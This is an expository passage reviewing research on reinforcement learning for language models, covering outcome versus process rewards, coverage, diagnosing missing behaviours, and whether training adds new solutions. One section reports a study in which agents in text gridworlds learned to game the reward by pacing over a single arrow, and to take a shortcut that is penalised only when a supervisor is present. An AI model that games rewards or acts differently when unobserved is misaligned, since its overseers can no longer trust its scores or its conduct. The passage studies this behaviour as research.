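In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study updates closer to plain REINFORCE. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, and each token comes from a list of k. The correct response earns a reward of 1, and any other response earns 0. The model is linear, meaning that a fixed function computes features of the text and training changes only the weights on those features.

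If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the number of reward checks that suffices is about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error the developer will accept, meaning the average probability of a wrong response after training. The margin γ measures how easy the task is to learn. For some set of weights with a total length of 1, the right next token scores at least γ higher than any other at every step, provided that the text so far is correct.

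The formula reflects how the method works. For each prompt, the method first tries the current policy. If that fails, it draws from an equal mixture of the starting model and uniformly random text until it finds the correct response or reaches a set number of tries. Each search takes about 1/α draws, and the learner makes about 1/γ² mistakes that require a search, much as in classical results on linear classifiers, so the searches take about 1/(αγ²) checks in total. The method also has to see about 1/(εγ²) prompts to bring the error down to ε, and each prompt needs at least one check. Adding these two numbers of checks gives the formula. A simpler version that makes one attempt per prompt needs about 1/(αεγ²) checks, because the factors 1/α and 1/ε are multiplied instead of added.

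With a margin of 0.1 and an acceptable error of 1 per cent, the formula gives these figures:

| Starting probability α | Reward checks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 10²² |

Real prompt sets mix easy and hard prompts, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. For a chosen ε, it is essentially the starting probability that all but a fraction ε of the prompts exceed. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts have a starting probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the rest have at least 0.01. A developer who accepts an error of 10 per cent can ignore the very hard prompts, and with a margin of 0.1 about 11,000 checks are enough. Reducing the error to 1 per cent requires solving most of the very hard prompts too, which takes about 10²² checks.

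Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count a prompt as outside the starting model's support when the model does little better on it than random choice. The chance of a correct response is then effectively zero but not exactly zero, because their softmax model gives every response some probability. The training needed can grow like k^N, exponentially in the response length N. They prove that no algorithm with the same starting model and outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case.

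Cleverer pre-training doesn't always get around this either. On some tasks, when there are too few labelled examples to reach an error of ε directly, the likelihood quantile is at most k^(−N), whatever the pre-training method. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pre-training reaches about that error without reinforcement learning. On these worst-case tasks, training with outcome rewards is therefore either nearly unnecessary or requires exponentially many attempts. Many practical tasks lie in between, like the MATH problems that Zhu and colleagues gave their Qwen model, which had many successes to learn from but could still improve a lot.

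### Checking each step

A combination lock becomes easy if it clicks after each correct digit. With ten digits to try at each of 20 positions, nobody needs more than 200 tries, compared with up to 10²⁰ for a silent lock. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar result for process rewards. They assume a checker that tells the learner after every token whether the response so far is correct. The number of checks is then about

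(N × min(1/α_token, k) + 1/ε) / γ²,

where α_token is the probability that the starting model gives to the least likely correct token, again at the quantile set by ε. Even if the starting model knows nothing, the cost grows with N × k instead of k^N. With 20 tokens, ten options for each, a margin of 0.1 and an acceptable error of 1 per cent, this comes to about 30,000 checks.

The method draws candidates for the first token until the checker accepts one, then does the same for the next. Its gain depends on information that an outcome reward doesn't contain. In the theorem, the checker supplies this information by correctly identifying which partial responses are correct. The step scores that Prakash and Buvanesh tried lacked it because they came from final outcomes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn the checker efficiently. They also assume a single correct response, while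 most mathematics problems have many valid solutions.

One experiment compared outcome rewards with process rewards on an artificial task with responses of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts clustered around 32 centres. After 1,000 updates of supervised training, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² at four of these centres. Policy gradient training followed, with 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each. With outcome rewards, the model improved at none of the four centres, and the overall test error levelled off. With process rewards, the average probability of a correct response at the four centres rose, and the test error kept falling.

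The failure with outcome rewards is unsurprising. The run made about 4.1 million attempts, or roughly 128,000 per centre. With a success probability below 10⁻¹² per attempt, the expected number of successes across the four centres was less than one millionth. The same starting model improved at these centres once the reward covered partial responses, which is the more informative result.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in a real model. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version. The post-trained model had higher likelihood quantiles over much of the range, but both models scored zero for small enough ε. They take this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support. The evidence is weak, because a problem with no correct answer in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of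 up to about 4.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k and top-p cut-offs, which can turn small probabilities into exact zeros.

The theorems cover only linear models with fixed features. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a deep network is approximately like training such a model. But a deep network can change its features, so success on some prompts may make it better at others in ways the theorems don't describe, as with the 93-point carry-over in the puzzle model.

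### How pre-training creates coverage

A starting model gets its coverage from the text it learned from. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, even when the model fits its data poorly by the usual measure, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the text, and it differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the data.

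They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where π_D is the distribution of the training data, π̂ is the trained model, and y is a response drawn from the data. It is the share of the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of the proper probability. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They describe the link to methods like GRPO as less well understood.

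Pre-training favours models with good coverage because of the logarithm in its objective. If a model gives a training example 1/N of the proper probability, its score falls by log N. A model that does this to many examples gets a low total score, so training doesn't select it. Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a bound that doesn't grow directly with response length, whereas the KL divergence can. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence rose in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile did not.

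In the same experiments, the KL divergence improved throughout pre-training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was a better predictor than KL divergence of whether at least one of N attempts succeeded. A developer who picks the version with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore start reinforcement learning with a worse model than if they had picked an earlier version.

These guarantees concern coverage of the training data as a whole, so they can hold while one rare behaviour is missing. Chen and colleagues give an example with only two possible responses, one of them rare. Suppose questions make up 1 in 10,000 responses in the source of the data, and the training set contains 10,000 responses. There is a 37 per cent chance that the set contains no questions. The model that fits it best then gives questions a probability of exactly zero, though a softmax model would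 only approach zero. With a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is at most 0.0001 because questions make up so little of the data. The profile stays this low even if the developer wants the assistant to ask questions.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the data contain good responses to the task. If 10 per cent of the answers to a question in the data are correct, a model that covers the data well will also cover correct answers, but will need about ten times as many samples. They see little hope of good coverage for a task that the data don't cover.

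### A test of absoluteness

Whether a gap is absolute depends on the model, the sampler, the prompts, the environment, the reward and the budget. For a fixed choice of all six, we can call it absolute when four conditions hold:

- The behaviour has no reachable probability, because it is either impossible or too rare for the budget.
- No partial success earns a reward.
- No easier task in the training set trains a skill that the behaviour shares.
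- No outside data, such as a worked example, enters the training.

A hypothetical agent must enter a fixed, randomly chosen 20-digit code. It starts with equal probabilities for all digits, has a budget of a billion attempts and earns a reward only for entering the whole code correctly. The original booking assistant, by comparison, samples from its full distribution and has a budget of a million attempts in groups of eight. Some of its training requests are for train tickets, and on those it already asks for a missing date fairly often and earns a reward for it.

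| Condition | 20-digit code | Booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable probability | Holds: the chance of even one success is 10⁻¹¹ | Fails: about 100 questions expected |
| No reward for partial success | Holds | Holds |
| No easier task with a shared skill | Holds: other codes reveal nothing about this one | Fails: asking for a date is similar to asking for a time |
| No outside data | Holds | Holds |

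The code passes the test, so its gap is absolute in this set-up, even though the agent could physically enter the right digits on its first attempt. Neither a larger reward nor a thousand times the budget would close the gap. Rewarding each correct digit would make the code learnable, as would a training example that contains it.

The booking assistant's gap is not absolute. Its 100 expected questions would fall into nearly 100 groups. With that many groups, the locked-chest curve gives a take-off chance of about 96 per cent, if the curve applies to assistants at all. Training on train tickets might teach the assistant to ask sooner. If it fails to learn in a short run, the developer should first consider a longer run or a better mix of requests.

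If one condition fails, learning is possible but not guaranteed. For example, after Clay and colleagues had trained a model to avoid the answer 117, partial credit was not enough for it to learn.

A change of software can make the booking assistant's gap harder to close even if the network's probabilities stay the same. With the top-p cut-off from the earlier example, its restaurant samples would contain no questions, however many were drawn. Practice with train tickets could still close the gap if it raised the probability of asking about restaurants above 5 per cent, where the sampler would no longer exclude it. If the assistant can only call the tools for booking and declining, neither practice on other tasks nor written examples of good questions will help until the developer gives it a way to ask.

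## How can one tell that a behaviour is missing?

The test of absoluteness starts from a known probability, but a developer usually has only a batch of attempts in which the behaviour never appears. Such a batch doesn't prove that the policy will never try the behaviour. A few checks that need little compute can narrow down the possible explanations before a long training run.

### What failed attempts prove

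If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n attempts without a success, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n.

| Attempts without a success | The rate could still be as high as |
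|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Zhu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both stopped at 256 attempts per problem. A problem with no success by then could still have a success rate of 1.2 per cent, which would put a success in about one of every 11 groups of eight attempts, often enough for training to work. But the booking assistant, which asks a question once in 10,000 attempts, would also ask none in 256 attempts 97 per cent of the time, so a count of zero doesn't show which of these two rates a behaviour has.

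When attempts cover several prompts, the bound applies to the average rate across those prompts. Suppose the assistant makes 100 attempts at each of 100 booking requests and never asks a question. Its average rate of asking is then below about 0.03 per cent, but on any one request the rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

Choosing problems because every attempt failed also weakens the bound. If 1,000 problems each had a success rate of 1.2 per cent, about 45 of them would show no success in 256 attempts. A developer who labelled those 45 unsolvable would be wrong about all of them, so problems chosen for their failures need to be tested again with new attempts.

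The attempts should also use the same temperature, cut-offs and length limit as the training run, since each of these can change the rate, even to zero. Someone has to decide what counts as the behaviour. If the behaviour is asking the user for missing information, a program that searches for question marks would wrongly count "Shall I confirm?" after a wrong guess and miss "Please tell me what time you want."

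### Scoring a written example

A developer who can read the model's token probabilities doesn't have to wait for the behaviour to appear. The developer writes an example of it, feeds the prompt and the example through the network, and reads off the probability of each token given the text before it. The probability of the whole example is the product of these numbers, or in logarithms

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

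where x is the prompt and y the example. Suppose the booking assistant gives these probabilities to the question "What time on Friday?":

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| What | 0.0004 |
| time | 0.3 |
| on | 0.1 |
| Friday | 0.8 |
| ? | 0.9 |

The product is about 0.0000086, or 1 in 116,000. Ordinary sampling would need 116,000 attempts on average to produce this wording once, while scoring it takes a single pass through the network. The table also shows that the first word is the biggest obstacle, with a probability of 1 in 2,500. Once the assistant has written "What", the rest of the question has a probability of about 1 in 46.

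The result is only a lower bound on the probability of asking, because thousands of other wordings, such as "Which time suits you?", also count and add to the total. Here the total is 1 in 10,000, nearly 12 times the figure for the one example. The difference can be enormous for long answers. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵, even if the model solves the problem in its own words half the time. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour is missing, though a high one is proof that it is available.

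Scoring more wordings raises the lower bound, as long as no wording is counted twice. Scoring only enough text to establish the behaviour also helps, because the probability of an opening includes every way of continuing it. Another option is to supply the first word and sample the model's continuations. If the model starts with "What" with probability 0.0004, and 20 of 100 continuations ask for a missing detail, the total probability of asking is at least about 0.0004 × 0.2, or 0.00008. This estimate is close to the true value and took 100 samples instead of tens of thousands.

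In the locked-chest game, switching to the hammer is a single action, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could read its probability directly. For an agent that takes many turns, the developer multiplies the probabilities of the agent's own tokens, keeping the environment's replies fixed. If those replies are random, the developer also has to multiply by their probabilities.

These scores describe the model's full distribution, so sampling cut-offs can still keep a wording with a positive score out of the training attempts.

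### Changing the prompt

If the model never shows the behaviour on the training prompts, the developer can ask for it directly. A model that asks good questions when told to, for example, doesn't lack the skill.

Changing a model's mode can also reveal a behaviour that seemed to be missing. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as an assistant that follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The model can be set to reason before it answers. It spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent with reasoning off, but at only 23.2 per cent of them with reasoning on. Someone who had tested the model only with reasoning off might have concluded that it couldn't choose silence, although the same parameters choose it at most of those moments with reasoning on. Reasoning also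 raised the share of useful moments at which the model failed to speak from 2.6 to 57.9 per cent, so the model did not simply get better at the task.

Failing to elicit a behaviour with one prompt is weak evidence that the behaviour is missing, because another prompt might work. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang et al., 2026) tested the language model GPT-4o in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The model's average reward was 0.58 with a plain prompt, 0.59 with an instruction to explore, and 0.71 when the prompt also laid out the agent's past actions as a tree, with notes on dead ends. Reward is an indirect measure of exploration, and the tree may have helped in other ways. Still, a developer who tried only the first two prompts would have underestimated what the model could do.

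Eliciting a behaviour with a new prompt does not change how likely it is under the original prompt. An assistant that asks a question whenever it is told to may still do so in only one of 10,000 attempts on its training prompts.

### Running a scripted expert

The developer also needs to know that the behaviour would earn a reward. The most direct check is to write a program that carries out the behaviour and run it in the training environment, with the same actions, time limit and scoring as the policy. If the program scores no better than the policy, the reward or the environment is at fault, and more exploration won't help.

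Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built this check into their method. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on simulated patients. In the diagnostic task, the agent starts with an incomplete case of chest or abdominal pain. It can ask about any of 18 findings, such as a symptom or a test result, and then chooses one of five actions. Each question lowers the reward by 0.03, so an action worth 0.90 yields 0.81 after three questions.

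They designed the simulator themselves, so they could calculate the best possible strategy, which they call the oracle. It sees only the answers it has asked for. At each turn it works out how each possible answer would change its choice of action, and it stops when no further question is worth the cost. They then compare it with an agent that always takes the same action and asks nothing:

gap = V_oracle − maxₐ E[U(μ, a)],

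where V_oracle is the oracle's average reward, μ is the patient's hidden condition and U(μ, a) is the value of action a for that condition. In the diagnostic task the gap was 0.161, so asking questions pays.

In another of their tasks, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, the gap was only 0.075. One training method brought the average number of questions to 2.67, close to the oracle's 2.77, but the trained agent scored −0.036, slightly below the untrained model's −0.022. Restoring a behaviour does little to raise the score when the environment gives little reward for it.

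The expert must use only information that the policy could find out. In MysteryPath, a script given the invisible path would walk straight to the goal, so it would not show whether searching for the path is worth the falls.

### Logging groups without a difference in reward

Once training has started, the easiest warning sign to check is the share of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. These groups contribute nothing to the update in GRPO. In the first training runs of Mendi and Bent, they made up about 15 of every 16 groups.

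The share of groups with no difference in reward doesn't show whether the model fails or succeeds on nearly every attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight has no difference in reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This equals 15/16 when the model succeeds on 0.8 per cent of attempts, and also when it succeeds on 99.2 per cent. The log should therefore count groups in which every attempt fails separately from groups in which every attempt succeeds.

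Mendi and Bent tested whether the lack of differences was limiting their model. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16 and extended training from 150 to 250 rounds. The share of groups without a difference fell to about 3 in 16, but accuracy on new conversations levelled off at the same point as before. The more varied attempts gave the algorithm more to learn from, but something else limited accuracy. They checked progress on only 60 conversations, so they could have missed a small improvement.

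A low share doesn't prove that no behaviour is missing either. In the locked-chest game, rewards differ within many groups only because the key worked in some attempts and failed in others, and none of those attempts may have used the hammer. If a program can recognise the behaviour, the developer should also log how many groups contain it and in how many of those it earns a reward.

### Behaviour missing from the training data

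Some gaps in agents and medical models began in the examples they learned from. Guan and colleagues counted the actions of WebShop agents built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They classed searching, opening, selecting and buying as task actions, and moving to the next page, going back or returning to the home page as exploratory. Only 0.10 per cent of the actions in the human examples were exploratory, or about one for every 275 shopping trips. They attribute this to hindsight, because the examples record a direct route to the product and leave out the detours.

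They compared an agent trained only on such examples with three that had further training. ETO learns from comparisons of whole attempts and IPR from comparisons of single steps, while STeCa adds corrections written by a stronger model. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of actions, assuming the percentages come from the 198 shopping tasks Guan and colleagues used in a later comparison.

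| Agent | Actions per task | Exploratory share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.33 | 0.00% | 0 |
| ETO | 4.32 | 0.35% | 3 |
| IPR | 4.39 | 0.11% | 1 |
| STeCa | 4.87 | 1.04% | 10 |

The counts show that exploration stayed rare after reinforcement learning, but they are too small to rank ETO and IPR. They are also too small to prove that supervised training removed the little exploration in the human examples, because zero in about 660 actions is compatible with any rate up to roughly 0.45 per cent. Meanwhile, average reward rose from 0.63 with examples alone to 0.66 with ETO and 0.70 with IPR, so the gap was not visible in the reward curve. The agents had become better at choosing among the options in front of them, and the share of their actions that selected options rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 30.

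It is less certain how much the missing behaviour would have earned. Guan and colleagues first used new examples to teach an agent to explore. It averaged 0.72, barely more than IPR. On the 44 tasks where IPR had scored below 0.5, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.45, while on the 80 tasks where IPR had a perfect score, it fell from 1.00 to 0.89. Exploration may well help most on hard tasks, but tasks counted as hard here because IPR scored low on them. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so any other agent would have tended to do better on those tasks.

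### Thinning out the emergencies

Murphy and Saenz deliberately created a gap by removing some or all of the high-risk cases, which call for emergency treatment, from the example dialogues they used to train their diagnostic agent before reinforcement learning. They then applied a test they call the latent support gate. The agent attempts each test case 12 times, and the case counts as supported if at least one attempt comes within 0.03 of the oracle's reward (0.03 is the penalty for asking one question). If no case that needs the behaviour is supported, they recommend improving the examples rather than starting reinforcement learning.

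With every high-risk example removed, the agent never chose emergency treatment and the gate failed. The gate passed when 30 per cent of the high-risk examples were kept, and the agent chose emergency treatment in 21 per cent of sampled attempts. All 14 high-risk test cases were supported in this second condition, but the average reward on them was poor, at −0.285. The average over all 200 test cases was 0.337, which hid this weakness.

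The gate is quick to run but coarse. Twelve failures on a single case are still consistent with a success rate of 22 per cent. If the agent made 12 attempts at each of the 14 high-risk cases, 168 failures would still be consistent with an average rate of about 1.8 per cent, which is enough for a long training run to find some successes. The booking assistant would almost certainly fail this gate too, although it would ask a question about 100 times in a million attempts. Failing the gate is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it is not yet evidence of an absolute gap.

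Murphy and Saenz tried two ways to repair the agent that had kept 30 per cent of the examples. The first gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the second trained asking and acting in separate phases.

| Agent | Average reward, high-risk cases | Supported high-risk cases | Questions per case | Average reward, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 | 0.337 |
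| Reward for informative questions | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 | 0.236 |
| Separate phases | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 | 0.292 |

With both methods, the agent avoided the worst outcomes more often, which raised its average on high-risk cases. But it mostly lost the near-optimal attempts it had been able to produce for every one of these cases. It asked too few questions after training with the first method and too many after the second, even of patients with nothing seriously wrong. Murphy and Saenz conclude that sampling the right behaviour is necessary for repair but does not guarantee it.

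The experiment gives some support to the second half of that conclusion, though each method had only one training run and there were only 14 cases. It did not test the first half, because the paper reports no attempt to repair the agent that never chose emergency treatment.

### Early competence at a rival behaviour

A gap can also develop during training, when the model quickly becomes good at something else. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* examines this in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games. In some of these games, the training reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four.

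In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. All four models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest ended with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Before training, both their reward and hidden score were well below zero, so they had not started with this habit. The researchers report that the models found the back-and-forth movement at once and never sampled a full lap.

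Most of the trouble lies in the reward, which is almost as high for going nowhere as for completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game, earned a reward of 24.07, so the smaller models would have gained hardly anything by doing the same. Laps therefore barely qualify as a higher-reward behaviour that the models missed. This weakens the researchers' explanation that the models were competent enough to head for the nearest reward, and that this cut off the search for anything better.

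The same doubt applies to Absent Supervisor, where a short route crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the penalty either way. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40, which the researchers estimate to be the maximum, with a hidden score of about 25. If the estimate is right, no untried route could have earned it much more reward. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a reward of about 25, so in those runs the model had yet to learn to take the safe route when the supervisor is present.

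The researchers used Absent Supervisor to test whether a prompt could keep the model exploring. The new prompt told the model to think about parts of the grid it had not visited and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same route as before, only later. The result did not change when the researchers showed the model its last ten steps instead of two, scored individual steps, or added a small bonus for randomness. A bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Since the shortcut earns more reward when nobody is watching, one would expect a model that explored both routes to choose it then. These tests are therefore weak evidence about whether such prompts can close a gap when the reward is sound.

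Island Navigation is a better test because its reward matches what the designers want. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. It loses one point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning early lost fewer points than wandering, so it scored well compared with the other attempts in the group. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, so it scores higher than drowning. One training run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and others did not, so a model of that size can learn the behaviour, and chance decided whether a run did. The smaller models may be incapable of it.

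The diagnostic agent of Murphy and Saenz learned a similar competing behaviour when they trained it on the final outcome alone, without thinning out any examples. Asking fewer questions was an easy way to raise the average reward, which rose from 0.251 to 0.285 over three runs while the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 per case. In one emergency, the oracle asked four questions, gave emergency treatment and earned a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. The untrained model had passed the latent support gate because it made a near-optimal attempt on one of the two high-risk test cases. After one of the three training runs, the model no longer made a near-optimal attempt on either case, so a developer who ran these checks only before training would have missed the loss.

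## Does reinforcement learning produce behaviour the starting model lacked?

Murphy and Saenz's agent scored higher on average after training, but in one run it lost its earlier ability to make good attempts in emergencies. Researchers have measured a similar trade-off in many language models but disagree about what it means. On the sharpening view, training only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. On the discovery view, training can also lead the model to solutions it could not produce before.

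### Why the starting model wins with many attempts

Both sides rely on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts, count the c successes and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. When k equals n, one success is enough for the problem to count as solved.

Training can raise pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose half the problems in an invented test set are routine and half are hard, with these success rates per attempt:

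| Model | Routine problems | Hard problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is over four times as accurate as the starting model on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solves nearly all of the set, while the trained model solves about half. The trained model's success rate on the hard problems has fallen a hundredfold, which barely affects its single-attempt average.

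Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their main experiment compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained using GRPO. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to competition questions. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

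They also counted which problems a starting model and its trained version could solve at all. Converted from percentages, the counts are:

| Solved by | AIME 2024 (1,024 attempts each) | MATH500 (128 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Starting model only | 4 | 18 |
| Trained model only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

If each problem that only one model solved was equally likely to be solved by either model, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur about 1 per cent of the time. A split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur one time in eight, so it is weaker evidence.

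Changing the training method made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, including GRPO, and with each the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. Increasing the group size from eight attempts to 32 helped slightly, as did sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to match the randomness of the starting model's output. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The result was milder in a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a much stronger commercial model, which solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than its starting model on one attempt, a lead that shrank with more attempts.

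Yue and colleagues go further and argue that every line of reasoning the trained models use was already present in the starting models. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the starting model as the starting model's own more typical answers. But a decisive step can be very unlikely and barely change the average. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent, although it makes the answer 10,000 times less likely. The test shows that the trained model's writing is typical of the starting model overall, but it can't rule out a rare step within that writing.

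### Solutions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted what training adds and removes. Softmax gives every answer some probability, so they replaced support with empirical support:

supp_ε(q) = {correct y : q(y|x) > ε}.

Here q is the model, x the problem, y an answer, and ε the probability below which an answer is unlikely to appear within the sampling budget. The budget was up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 elsewhere. If all 8,192 attempts fail, the 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 0.04 per cent. Attempts that reach the same correct answer count as one solution, so a new method for a problem the model could already solve does not count as a gain.

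| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

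Every model lost more solutions than it gained. Chance would produce some gains and losses even between two copies of the same model, because an answer near the cut-off may turn up in one sample and not in another. That could explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but chance would not produce 163 losses and only 36 gains. OLMo-2-1B, the smallest model in the table, is an exception to the claim that gains are negligible, since about one in ten of the solutions it reached after training was new.

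The ProRL models matter most for the dispute, because Liu and colleagues (2025) designed ProRL to show what much longer training can do. It penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, but periodically resets that reference so that learning can continue. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Liu and colleagues found this expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the starting model did poorly, such as puzzles with letters drawn on a grid. Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which confirms some of these gains. On certain puzzles, including one-dimensional pattern completion and colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the trained model found solutions that the starting model missed. Losses on other tasks outweighed these gains. Version 2 of the ProRL model gained 12 more solutions than version 1 but also lost 12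 more, so both had a net loss of 127. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while the ProRL model solved 83.3 per cent.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, re-examined ProRL's second version along with 19 other released models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. All of them were trained from models that already reasoned at length before answering. Such models can fail by running out of tokens, so Yang divided the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the accuracy gained on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus what the starting model scored on problems where the trained model did the same. Yang subtracts the second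 figure because a model often fails all eight attempts at a problem it can solve.

Net reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on two sets of physics problems and two of mathematics. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit. For ProRL's second version, this explained the whole gain on physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps barely correlated with reach (0.13).

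Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Of the 121 cases found with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 disappeared when the attempts were repeated, and nine differed only in the form of the answer. Three of the 121 remained, along with two of the other 23, for a total of five cases, or 3.5 per cent of the 144. Counting all 144 as discoveries would have been a large overestimate.

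These figures probably understate the amount of new behaviour a little. Reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish, and some of those may have needed a new idea as well as more tokens. One of the two physics sets was also limited to problems that another model could sometimes solve. But on 671 physics problems without that filter, net reach was still only between −0.6 and 1.8 points.

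### A puzzle family learned from zero

The clearest evidence for discovery comes from Sun and colleagues, who built a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Many of the tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution in its training data. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

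Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023 per cent. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test.

They then trained in two stages. In the first, each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 updates, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test. In the second stage, they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly. The trained model solved every puzzle in the test set.

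Going from no successes to all of them is a far larger change than any in Wu and colleagues' counts. The tests supplied information about partial success, which moved the policy to a region where complete solutions occasionally appeared, so this was not a plain outcome reward reinforcing behaviour that never occurred. Practice on related puzzle families could have the same effect. Adding earlier successful attempts back into later groups made the breakthrough come sooner, but accuracy then rose more slowly. On a harder family, where the factory has to add something to the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed them all.

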